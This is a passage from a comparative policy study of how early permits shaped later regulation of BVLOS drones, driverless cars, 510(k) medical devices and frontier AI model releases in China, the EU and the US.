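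Two participants accounted for 95 per cent of BEYOND's BVLOS flights. In 2018, Beijing's officials likewise depended mostly on Baidu's tests. Both regulators had data from many trips but knew little about how other operators would perform.

The FAA gradually approved more ambitious flights. In August 2023 it let Phoenix Air Unmanned inspect power lines and pipelines beyond visual line of sight, below 400 feet and over certain roads and thinly populated areas. The FAA (2023) said data from these flights would inform its rules. Two weeks later it gave similar permission to the parcel company UPS and the technology firm uAvionix. The agency had asked for public comments on these requests, which showed that it did not see them as routine repeats of earlier grants. In July 2024 it let several companies fly beyond visual line of sight in the same airspace in North Texas, using a shared traffic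 management system to keep their drones apart.

### What the 26,870 approvals count

The inspector general's audit also reported that FAA approvals for BVLOS operations rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, a figure that has been widely repeated. An article in Commercial UAV News quotes the audit's sentence but treats the approvals as waivers. That cannot be right, because the same audit counted only 190 BVLOS waivers, held by 134 operators, by October 2024.

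Other kinds of permission are too few to make up the difference. At the time of the audit, the FAA had issued six air carrier certificates to drone delivery companies. Its exemptions for agricultural drones covered 38 models, and even in 2025 it counted only just over 2,000 agricultural drone operators.

The figure most likely counts individual operations that the FAA allowed, since one waiver or exemption can cover thousands of flights. This would also explain the audit's forecast that the number would pass one million by 2027, which would be implausibly high for a count of permits. This is an inference, because the sentence quoted from the audit does not define an approval. The rise from 1,229 to 26,870 is good evidence that BVLOS activity grew, but not that the FAA made 26,870 separate decisions or that as many companies had permission.

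The number of BVLOS waivers is uncertain. AUVSI's count of 203 for 2024 is higher than the auditors' total of 190 for the whole period to October 2024. AUVSI and the auditors may have treated renewals, expired waivers or waivers of several provisions differently. Eight years after Part 107 took effect, the FAA had issued a few hundred BVLOS waivers at most on either count.

### The proposed Part 108

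On 7 August 2025 the FAA published a proposal for routine BVLOS flights, known as Part 108. It would cover deliveries, farming, surveying, public safety and some other uses. Operators of smaller fleets would need a permit, and those with larger fleets or riskier flights would need a certificate and face closer supervision. A delivery company could run up to 100 drones under a permit.

| Feature | BVLOS waivers and exemptions | Proposed Part 108 |
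|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FAA, case by case | The FAA, under general criteria |
| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Usually flights below 400 feet in a described area or along a route | Flights at or below 400 feet, from access-controlled sites, in areas the FAA approves; fleet limits for permit holders |
| What evidence comes first | The applicant's own case that the flight is safe | The manufacturer's declaration that the drone meets accepted standards, and the operator's application |
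| Who answers for violations and harm | Mainly the pilot in charge and the waiver or exemption holder | Mainly the company, which must appoint an operations supervisor |
| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | Accident reports; monthly flight data for many operators; the FAA can cancel a waiver | Regular reports and records for all operators; the FAA can suspend or revoke a permit or certificate |

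The proposal takes several of its features from the waivers. Flights would stay below 400 feet, and operators would still need FAA approval for each area, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The proposal also has special rules for flights close to power lines, railways and pipelines, where waiver holders have often worked because other aircraft rarely fly there. Data reporting also has a precedent, since operators with exemptions, air carrier certificates or medium- and high-risk waivers already had to submit monthly flight data, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration*.

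Part 108 would break with earlier practice mainly by not requiring an individually licensed pilot for each flight. Staff could oversee many largely automated drones, and the company would carry more of the responsibility. Shenzhen made a similar change for driverless cars in its 2026 amendment. The 2022 law made the driver of a Level 4 car liable even while the car was driving itself, but the amended law makes the owner or manager liable.

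The most disputed provision concerns right of way. Drones under Part 107 must yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, a crewed aircraft that was not electronically broadcasting its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft using airports or heliports, for the busiest controlled airspace, and for the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, including those that do not broadcast. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period to hear more about this provision.

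The FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, and the rule was still under review the next day (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The text is not public, and the FAA may have changed the right-of-way provision or others. Until the rule takes effect, companies still need waivers or exemptions for BVLOS flights.

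### Near misses, security fears and crashes

In December 2015, the FAA began requiring owners to register all but the lightest drones because pilots had reported drones near their aircraft. The agency skipped the usual public comment period, citing the growing number of unsafe flights. It was responding to a long series of incidents rather than a single accident. A court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year.

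Security fears had a larger effect on commercial permits. The FAA had planned to propose rules for flight over people by early 2017, but law enforcement and security agencies objected that they could not tell who was flying a drone above a crowd. When the FAA made its proposal in 2019, it said it would first finish a rule on remote identification, which requires a drone to broadcast an identifier, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point so that police can find the person responsible. The FAA issued both rules together, and drones generally need remote identification for sustained flight over open-air crowds. Most operators had to comply with the identification rule from September 2023, although the FAA did not fully enforce it until March 2024.

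Work on the identification rule had begun before a collision in September 2017 strengthened the argument for it. Congress had ordered work on remote identification standards in July 2016, and an FAA advisory committee was already meeting when a hobbyist in New York flew a drone out of sight and hit an Army helicopter. The helicopter landed safely with damage to a rotor blade.

Many of the most alarming incidents have involved people breaking existing rules. In January 2025 a drone flown illegally near the Palisades wildfire in Los Angeles hit a firefighting aircraft, leaving a hole in its wing and grounding it for days. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, describes the case and adds that the FAA received about 93 drone notifications in January 2026, some from aircraft that had to take evasive action. Such incidents are a reason to identify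 drones and enforce the rules, but they are little evidence of how safely companies fly under waivers.

Crashes of delivery drones are more relevant. In December 2024 two of Amazon's drones crashed in rain at a test site in Oregon, and the company paused deliveries early the next year while it changed their software. On 1 October 2025 two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Federal investigators examined the crash, but Amazon resumed local deliveries within days. The crane collision came almost two months after the FAA published its proposal for Part 108, so it could have influenced only the final rule, particularly on how drones detect temporary obstacles. Neither incident led the FAA to withdraw BVLOS permission from the whole industry.

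Public alarm may also have slowed the proposal. People in New Jersey and nearby states reported mysterious drones in late 2024, while the White House was reviewing the draft. Commercial UAV News lists the sightings and the departure of the FAA's head in January 2025 among the industry's problems at the time, but the draft was already late before either happened.

### Lock-in, caution or slow rulemaking?

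The line-of-sight rule meets the first test of lock-in because it has persisted since 2014, even though the FAA had a clear opportunity to change it when it revised Part 107 in 2021.

The drone case also comes closer to passing the third test than the rules for driverless cars in Arizona or Beijing, because officials preferred general rules to waivers. The FAA started the BEYOND program in 2020 to replace waivers with such rules. An advisory committee delivered detailed recommendations for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in March 2022, and in 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to write a rule.

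The case for lock-in fails the second test. Companies with waivers have spent money to meet the terms, but most of the industry wants the general rule, and AUVSI has pressed for it repeatedly. Waiver holders mainly want a smooth transition. The strongest opposition comes from private pilots who do not want to buy new equipment or give way to drones. They rely on an aviation principle much older than the drone permits, that pilots look out for each other and follow the same right-of-way rules. The early permits reinforced this principle by making drones yield to everyone.

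The pilots' opposition qualifies the prediction that early permits are easier to loosen than to tighten. In 2016, dropping the requirement that drone operators hold a private pilot's licence placed little burden on other users of the airspace. Letting drones fly out of their operators' sight could impose new duties on those users, so loosening the rules for permit holders can tighten them for others.

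Caution explains part of the delay. The FAA needs some assurance that drones can avoid aircraft without a human lookout, and the BEYOND flights provided little evidence of this because nearly all of them had observers. The problem was partly circular, since the FAA wanted evidence from unobserved flights before allowing them widely. Congress shared the concern, and in December 2020 it asked the FAA how it would resolve several complex safety problems before allowing BVLOS flights. The FAA (2023) sent its answer in June 2023. In February 2026 GAO still found that the FAA needed specific plans for how drones would communicate with other aircraft and avoid them, and the Transportation Department agreed.

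The FAA also made poor use of the evidence it had. The U.S. Department of Transportation said in August 2026 that BEYOND had produced critical data for the coming rule, but a year earlier the inspector general had found that the FAA did not combine flight data from its various offices and that the data were of limited use for writing rules. A few more years of waivers under the same system might not have taught the FAA much more.

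The dates point to slow rulemaking as the other main cause.

| Rule | Proposal published | Final rule published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 | February 2015 | June 2016 | 16 months |
| Night flight and flight over people | February 2019 | January 2021 | 23 months |
| Remote identification | December 2019 | January 2021 | 12 months |
| Part 108 (BVLOS) | August 2025 | Not published by 8 December 2026 | 16 months so far |

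Most of the delay came before the FAA proposed Part 108, its BVLOS rule, and progress after that was not unusually slow. Almost nine years passed between Part 107 taking effect and the proposal, and the FAA had the advisory committee's recommendations for the last three and a half of them. Michael Robbins, AUVSI's president, told Congress in 2025 that the Transportation Department had held on to the draft until mid-November 2024, two months after the statutory deadline for publishing it. The proposal was published almost nine months later. President Trump had ordered the FAA in June 2025 to publish it within 30 days, and the agency missed that deadline by a month.

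Caution therefore best explains why the FAA kept the line-of-sight rule before 2022, when it had little experience of BVLOS flights and no detailed proposal. After that, slow rulemaking is the better explanation, although the two overlap because safety worries can also slow drafting. Neither the waivers nor investments based on them seem to have forced the FAA to keep the rule.

The waivers may still have prolonged the delay by making a general rule less urgent. An established company that needed to fly BVLOS could usually apply for permission, so Congress and the FAA never faced the pressure that a complete ban would have created. This effect would differ from the switching-cost example, in which each new permit holder made change more expensive. There is no direct evidence that the waivers made officials see a general rule as less urgent, and the industry continued to lobby hard.

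The FAA expects to keep using exceptions even with Part 108 in place. Its 2026 strategy includes a new kind of waiver under Section 927 of the 2024 act, and the agency has begun using AI to process Part 107 waivers faster. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* already describe the BVLOS rule as a starting point.

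## What persisted, what was revised and why

The table compares the early rules in each place with those in force at the start of December 2026. It leaves out the FAA's proposed Part 108, which is not final. It also leaves out measures that ended without changing a rule, such as Arizona's suspension of Uber and China's halt to new permits. "Technical progress" includes growth of the industry. "Planned review" means a revision officials had announced or scheduled, such as turning a pilot into law. "Politics" means a choice leaders made on policy grounds.

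| Feature | Arizona (from 2015) | California (from 2012) | Beijing (from 2017) | Shenzhen (from 2022) | US drones (from 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Replaced: the legislature sets the terms instead of the governor (politics) | Persisted | Replaced: city departments take over from the joint body and the zone's office (planned review) | Persisted | Persisted |
| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Persisted | Loosened: driverless cars, fares, heavy trucks (technical progress) | Loosened: fares, empty cars, more roads (planned review) | Loosened: Level 4 cars without drivers (technical progress, politics) | Loosened: night flights, flights over people (planned review) |
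| What evidence comes first | Tightened: a written statement for cars with nobody inside (technical progress) | Tightened: safety case and minimum mileage (planned review) | Persisted | Persisted, apart from batch tests of identical cars | Replaced: a written test for the pilot instead of a petition (planned review) |
| Who answers for violations and harm | Replaced: the automated system counts as the driver (technical progress) | Tightened: police notices to companies (incidents) | Replaced: national law governs liability (limits of the city's powers) | Replaced: the owner or manager instead of the driver (technical progress) | Persisted |
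| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | Loosened: suspension only after a set procedure (politics) | Tightened: more reports, partial restrictions (incidents, planned review) | Replaced in part: few general rules on suspension (planned review) | Persisted | Loosened: fewer accident reports (planned review); tightened: registration (incidents) |

Eight of the 25 entries persisted. Incidents were a cause in three of the other 17, and the rules became stricter each time. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Arizona's 2015 order required a human able to direct the car, and its 2018 order required a written statement instead, which could count as a replacement.

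### The deciding body

The deciding body stayed the same in three of the five cases, and no other feature persisted in as many. Arizona is a partial exception, because the legislature took over from the governor but companies still send their paperwork to ADOT.

California's DMV already registered vehicles, the FAA already controlled the airspace, and Shenzhen's traffic police already issued number plates, so these bodies would probably have become the regulators whatever the first permits looked like. Beijing's zone office, the only body in the table set up specially for the new technology, is the one that lost its guaranteed role.

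### Limits on place and scale

Limits on where, how and at what scale companies could operate were loosened in four of the five cases. Rules on who is responsible for violations and harm also changed in four, but usually just once, often because the car no longer had a driver. The limits on operation changed repeatedly, partly because many of them appear only in individual permits.

Arizona is an exception because it set almost no limits to begin with. Two limits lasted more than a decade. California's ban on heavy automated vehicles ended in 2026, and the FAA's line-of-sight rule is still in force. In both cases an organised group outside the industry had reasons to oppose the change. Truck drivers feared for their jobs, and private pilots did not want to give way to drones. Few people had comparable reasons to oppose letting robotaxis run later at night.

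### What incidents changed

After incidents, California required reports of stalled cars, set deadlines for answering emergency crews, and introduced police notices. The FAA made owners register their drones after reports of near misses. Companies could still do most of what they had done before.

The DMV gave only a general reason for its new power to restrict a permit without suspending it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, supports a link to Cruise, noting that the new powers mirror the voluntary cut Cruise made to its fleet in August 2023. The paper also attributes AB 1777 to the concerns of San Francisco's public safety officials.

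Officials have good reason to ask for reports after an incident, because the incident often exposes how little they knew. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had learned of stalled cars only through social media and the news.

In many cases officials acted against one company without changing the general rules. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign after its automated system shut down. Small rounding errors had caused the software to falsely detect a mismatch in its position data. The DMV withdrew the company's permit and by late 2022 had restored it on the condition that a safety driver be present. The rules for other companies stayed the same.

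Pennsylvania and China are exceptions to the pattern of reports and response duties. Pennsylvania, which is not in the table, changed its evidence requirement after the death in Tempe. China's ministries stopped all expansion after the Wuhan outage, but only for a few months.

A new duty can also look like a response to an incident that it predates. California's DMV proposed a 30-second limit for answering emergency officials' calls months before San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. During the power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one call to the company stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

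### Experience and loosening

Governments usually loosened rules after operators had gained experience. Beijing required companies to log a minimum mileage at one stage before applying for the next. The FAA wrote its conditions for night flights into a general rule after years of using them in waivers, and Shenzhen's legislators dropped the driver requirement after companies had run taxis without drivers.

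Arizona allowed companies to run cars with no one inside before they had tried it in the state. The FAA's rule for drone flights over people depended more on injury research than on experience with waivers. California opened its roads to heavy self-driving trucks after companies had gained experience in other states.

Officials deciding whether to drop a condition also need evidence from operating without it. Most of the FAA's data on drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) came from flights with human lookouts, so it did not test whether the lookouts were needed. A city would have the same problem if it wanted to remove supervisors from driverless cars but had records only of trips with a supervisor on board.

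The table partly supports the prediction that early permits are easier to loosen than to tighten. None of the four places with driverless cars, once they had allowed cars to run empty, went on to require a safety driver in every car or reduce the area open to all companies. The exception is California, which added evidence and reporting duties after Waymo had driven 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The prediction therefore holds better for conditions that determine how a company builds its cars and runs its service than for paperwork.

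### Persistence and lock-in

Some early features persisted inside entries that changed overall. The table applies the three tests of lock-in to five of the most durable.

| Early feature still in force | Did officials have a chance to change it? | Had the early decision made change costly? | Did officials prefer an available alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona's reliance on companies' own statements | Yes, in 2019 and 2021 | Little sign of it | No sign of it |
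| California's $5 million insurance requirement | Yes, in the 2024 law | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| No outside indicator on California's driverless cars | Yes, in 2026 | Possibly | Yes, at first |
| Beijing's staged approvals | Yes, in 2024 | To some extent | No sign of it |
| The FAA's line-of-sight rule | Yes, in 2021 | Little; most opposition came from older aviation practice | Yes, a general BVLOS rule |

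None of the five clearly passes all three tests. The indicator, a signal to first responders, comes closest among the driverless-car rules. The DMV dropped its proposal for the indicator after companies objected. If it did so because refitting existing fleets would be expensive, this is a small case of lock-in. But the DMV may have decided that the indicator was a bad idea, in which case it no longer preferred it to the existing rules.

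The evidence that first permits lock in later regulation is weak so far, but that evidence could strengthen. Waymo carried 1.37 million passengers in California in September 2025, so a rule that disrupted its service would now affect many people besides the company.

### How much five cases can show

With five cases, chance alone could produce some of these patterns. For example, the deciding body persisted in three of the five cases, and the rule on who answers for harm persisted in one. If those four persistent entries were placed at random among the ten in the two rows, at least three would fall in the deciding-body row about a quarter of the time.

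The cases are also not independent. Officials in Beijing and Shenzhen, for example, looked to places that had acted earlier, and both cities answer to the same national government. When two places end up with similar rules, they may have learned the same lesson separately, or one may have copied the other's guess.

The period is also short. Shenzhen's law is four years old, so "persisted" there means only that a feature survived one major revision. Costs that would lock in a rule may take decades to build up.

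A more serious difficulty is that the first permit and the later rules may have the same political cause. Doug Ducey, who issued Arizona's first order, was still governor when the legislature passed the statute. If Arizona's leaders favoured light regulation throughout, they would probably have written a similar statute without any earlier order. The resemblance between the order and the statute fits this explanation as well as it fits the claim that the order shaped the statute, so it cannot show which is right.

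A change of government would be a better test. A Democrat succeeded Ducey as governor in 2023, but Republicans still controlled the legislature, which would have had to amend the statute. The most useful comparison would be between two places that had similar politics and industries but whose first permits differed by chance. Arizona's and California's first rules differed partly because of their politics, so they don't fit.

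The reasons a department gives for a change are also imperfect evidence of what caused it. It may cite industry practice when an embarrassing incident prompted the change, or cite an incident to justify a change it already wanted. Comparing dates rules out some of these explanations but cannot show what officials were thinking.

### A system built on earlier approvals

Unlike the laws on driverless cars and drones in these cases, US law on medical devices requires officials to judge a new applicant by comparison with an earlier one. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can sell many new devices if it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate.

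The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), which the FDA commissioned from this national advisory body, explains how this came about. Before 1976 most devices reached the market without any FDA review. Congress then divided devices into three classes by risk. New devices in the highest class, Class III, would generally need premarket approval, for which the company must show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. For moderate-risk devices, the company would notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling them and show that they were equivalent to something on sale before the 1976 law. Congress meant this route as a temporary measure while the FDA classified everything already on the market.

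In 1990 Congress allowed companies to use newer devices as predicates too. A company can therefore compare device D with C, which the FDA cleared by comparison with B, which it had cleared by comparison with A. A device counts as equivalent if it has the same intended use and technological characteristics as its predicate. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

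Even if the comparison at each step is sound, D's safety can still be unknown. When the FDA classified the devices already on sale in 1976, its advisers considered types of device and did not check whether each product was safe and effective. If nobody tested A, the chain shows only that D is about as safe and effective as an untested device.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose each new device could fail 10 per cent more often than its predicate without anyone noticing. After seven steps, the failure rate would be 1.1<sup>7</sup>, or about 1.95 times the original. The 10 per cent figure is only illustrative, but seven steps is realistic. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165.

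### The ancestry of a hip implant

The best-known failure involves DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in 2008. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a report by a professional society for regulatory specialists, the implant's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled a feature of some earlier device. No earlier device had combined all three.

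*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's ancestry through 95 devices to three metal hips from before 1976. Those three had long been out of use because patients needed repeat surgery far more often than with other hips. They could still support the implant's clearance because a device that a company withdraws voluntarily remains a valid predicate unless the FDA orders it off the market or a court finds it misbranded.

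DePuy later recalled the ASR XL. Metal-on-metal hips often had repeat surgery rates at least four times those of traditional hip replacements, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). In Australia, which keeps a national register of joint replacements, the ASR's high rate of repeat surgery was apparent after nine months. Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have revealed it before the implant went on sale.

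These hips were Class III devices, so the comparison route was supposed to be temporary for them. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for requiring premarket approval for the older types in that class. The FDA proposed this requirement for metal-on-metal total hips in January 2013, and it took effect in May 2016, according to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. Manufacturers could then no longer sell such hips without approval. The failures may have sped up the change, but Congress had already ordered it.

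### The 2011 review and the defence of 510(k)

The Institute of Medicine concluded that the FDA's 510(k) process for medical devices could not become a real check on safety and effectiveness while it relied on comparison with any previously cleared device. Its committee recommended replacing the process for moderate-risk devices and thought that investing further in it would waste the FDA's limited resources. But the committee did not have enough information to design a replacement and wanted the FDA to collect it first.

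Defenders of 510(k) can draw some of their better arguments from the same committee, which did not believe that unsafe devices were causing a public health crisis and thought that long use of older devices in medical practice gave some confidence in them. But it found the data on how devices performed after sale too poor to reveal much about harm, so the absence of a visible crisis is only modestly reassuring.

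Pilot (2011), a lawyer, made a broader defence in *Stifling Medical Device Innovation*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Pilot argued that the American device industry had improved or extended millions of lives and that growing regulatory burdens were driving research to Europe. The committee thought existing data could not settle whether 510(k) helped or hindered innovation, so the claim about lost research is hard to assess.

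The number of devices is a more practical argument. About a third of devices entering the market in 2011 came through 510(k), and only 1 per cent through premarket approval, the stricter route. Moving all the 510(k) devices to premarket approval would have multiplied that route's workload by about thirty. Premarket approval has failures too. According to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved over the last decade later had serious recalls. The figure shows that approval doesn't guarantee safety, but not that premarket approval works worse than 510(k), because the devices it covers are riskier to start with.

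Predicates with known problems also seem to be uncommon. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3 per cent of devices rely on a recalled predicate. This supports narrow reform more than complete replacement, although the estimate doesn't measure problems with the many predicates that nobody has studied closely.

### Reforms up to 2026

The FDA has made few fundamental changes since the 2011 review. In 2018 it considered retiring older predicates but moved away from the idea after reading public comments, MedTech Dive reported. In 2023 it published three draft guidance documents instead. *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, one of the three, advises companies to prefer predicates without a design-related recall, but this advice would not be binding even in final form.

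The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed all three drafts as "under construction", below the documents the agency had made a priority. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's main priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

The FDA has stopped requiring 510(k) notifications for some devices. It published a list of further exemptions in 2026, and AdvaMed (2026), which represents device makers, thanked the agency for doing so.

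### Is 510(k) locked in?

One part of the system, the rule that let companies use voluntarily withdrawn devices as predicates, did pass the three tests, at least until 2012. It had survived several revisions of the law. RAPS reported that Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, called for an end to the rule but said the law required the agency to accept such predicates. He therefore preferred an alternative but could not adopt it without Congress. A 2012 law gave the FDA some help with the problem, though less directly than critics in Congress had wanted.

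The case for the whole system is weaker. It has persisted for fifty years, and replacing it would be very expensive because so many products depend on it. But replacing it also requires an alternative, and in 2011 the committee that wanted one did not know enough to design it. The system itself may be partly responsible for that lack of knowledge, because a regulator that checks only whether a device resembles its predicate collects little information about whether either one works.

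The FAA also compared early requests for drone exemptions with ones it had already granted, but no statute required this, and within two years the agency had a general rule.

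## The first decisions that permit or restrict frontier AI

Officials who decide whether the public may use a new AI model have few earlier decisions to refer to. China has approved chatbots one at a time since August 2023. The US government began to influence individual releases in June 2026, although no law requires companies to ask it first. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable models, but a company that follows these laws can release a model without anyone's approval.

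### China: approval before a public launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require companies offering public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing is formally a registration but works as a permit, because local officials test the service, the national regulator decides, and the company waits for the result before launching. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, after the first approvals.

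The tests deal mostly with the content of a model's answers. A technical document of February 2024 lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and copyright infringement. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025. China set the kind of pass-or-fail criteria for chatbots that California's DMV had rejected for driverless cars. However, a model could meet all of these criteria and still be very good at breaking into computers.

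The regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. A company that builds an app on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure. The first approval therefore supplies much of the evidence for later products, as a previously cleared device (a "predicate") does for a new medical device.

Regulators have both loosened and tightened the rules. The final measures are less strict than the April 2023 draft and exempt research and services that are not open to the public. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

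### Laws that require disclosure

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

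Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU does not require a permit for these models, but the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per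 violation but cannot use the law to stop a release.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the provision closest to a permit condition. Hochul and the legislature agreed to drop that ban and to base the law partly on California's earlier one.

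### The US government and three models

Since August 2024 a federal institute has had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. The government became much more involved after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected partners. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

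The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

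Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that week. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended both for all users, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). US export law can treat access by a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to block all users.

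Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official gave a second reason, that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the weaknesses had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). California also acted against Cruise partly because of how the company had dealt with officials, but the DMV gave its reasons in a formal order. The official who criticized Anthropic was unnamed, and the administration had been in a legal dispute with the company since February.

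Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July, after 12 days of restricted access, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Later that month the government was also choosing which companies could get early access to new models, according to two unnamed sources in a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases.

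Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

At the end of September, six AI companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not replace the summer's controls, because a company's promise to audit itself does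 not change the government's power over exports.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Critics on the left and right say the Trump administration has in effect created a licensing or approval system for frontier AI. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no single step created the system but that together they did, because the controls on Anthropic showed every other company what could happen if it refused a request. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the order an involuntary approval system.

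The controls on Fable and Mythos are better evidence for this than the clearance of GPT-5.6, because they were legally binding. GPT-5.6 was under no reported legal restriction, so its clearance on 8 July was not strictly a permit. OpenAI planned an open launch, changed it when the government asked, and waited for clearance. It may have done this because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic, as the Center for American Progress assumes. It may also have wanted good relations with the government for other reasons, since it had already been sharing its plans with officials. Either way, a second company has now complied, which makes it easier for officials to expect the same from a third.

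The legal basis for anything broader is weak. The online law journal Just Security argued that the administration could not require permits without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. The export controls avoided this problem for two models, but they are poorly suited to a general permit system because export law governs foreign access, while much of the danger from a model could come from domestic users.

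The table compares all these arrangements in early December 2026.

| Feature | China's registration | EU AI Act | California and New York | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Permit | Disclosure and safety duties | Mainly disclosure duties | Voluntary on paper; close to a permit for some models |
| Who decides | The internet regulator, after local tests | The company releases; the Commission supervises | The company releases; the state enforces | The White House and the Commerce Department; the NSA's head decides which models are covered |
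| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Approved services for the public in China | Any model, with more duties above a computing threshold | Any model, with duties above a higher threshold | Release to vetted partners first, then to the public |
| What evidence comes first | Test questions and checks on training data | Technical documents; risk assessments for the largest models | The company's own published framework and report | Classified tests of cyber capability |
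| Who answers for violations and harm | The service provider | The developer, with fines | The developer, with penalties | Not covered in the order |
| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | Officials can suspend a service | Serious incident reports; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Incident reports within days; no power to withdraw a model | No reporting duty in the order; export controls |

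China's system and US federal practice are the only ones in which officials have decided whether a particular model could be released to the public. China tests mainly for unwanted content and the United States for hacking ability, so neither government would learn much about the risks it cares about from the other's decisions.

### Two bills on one day

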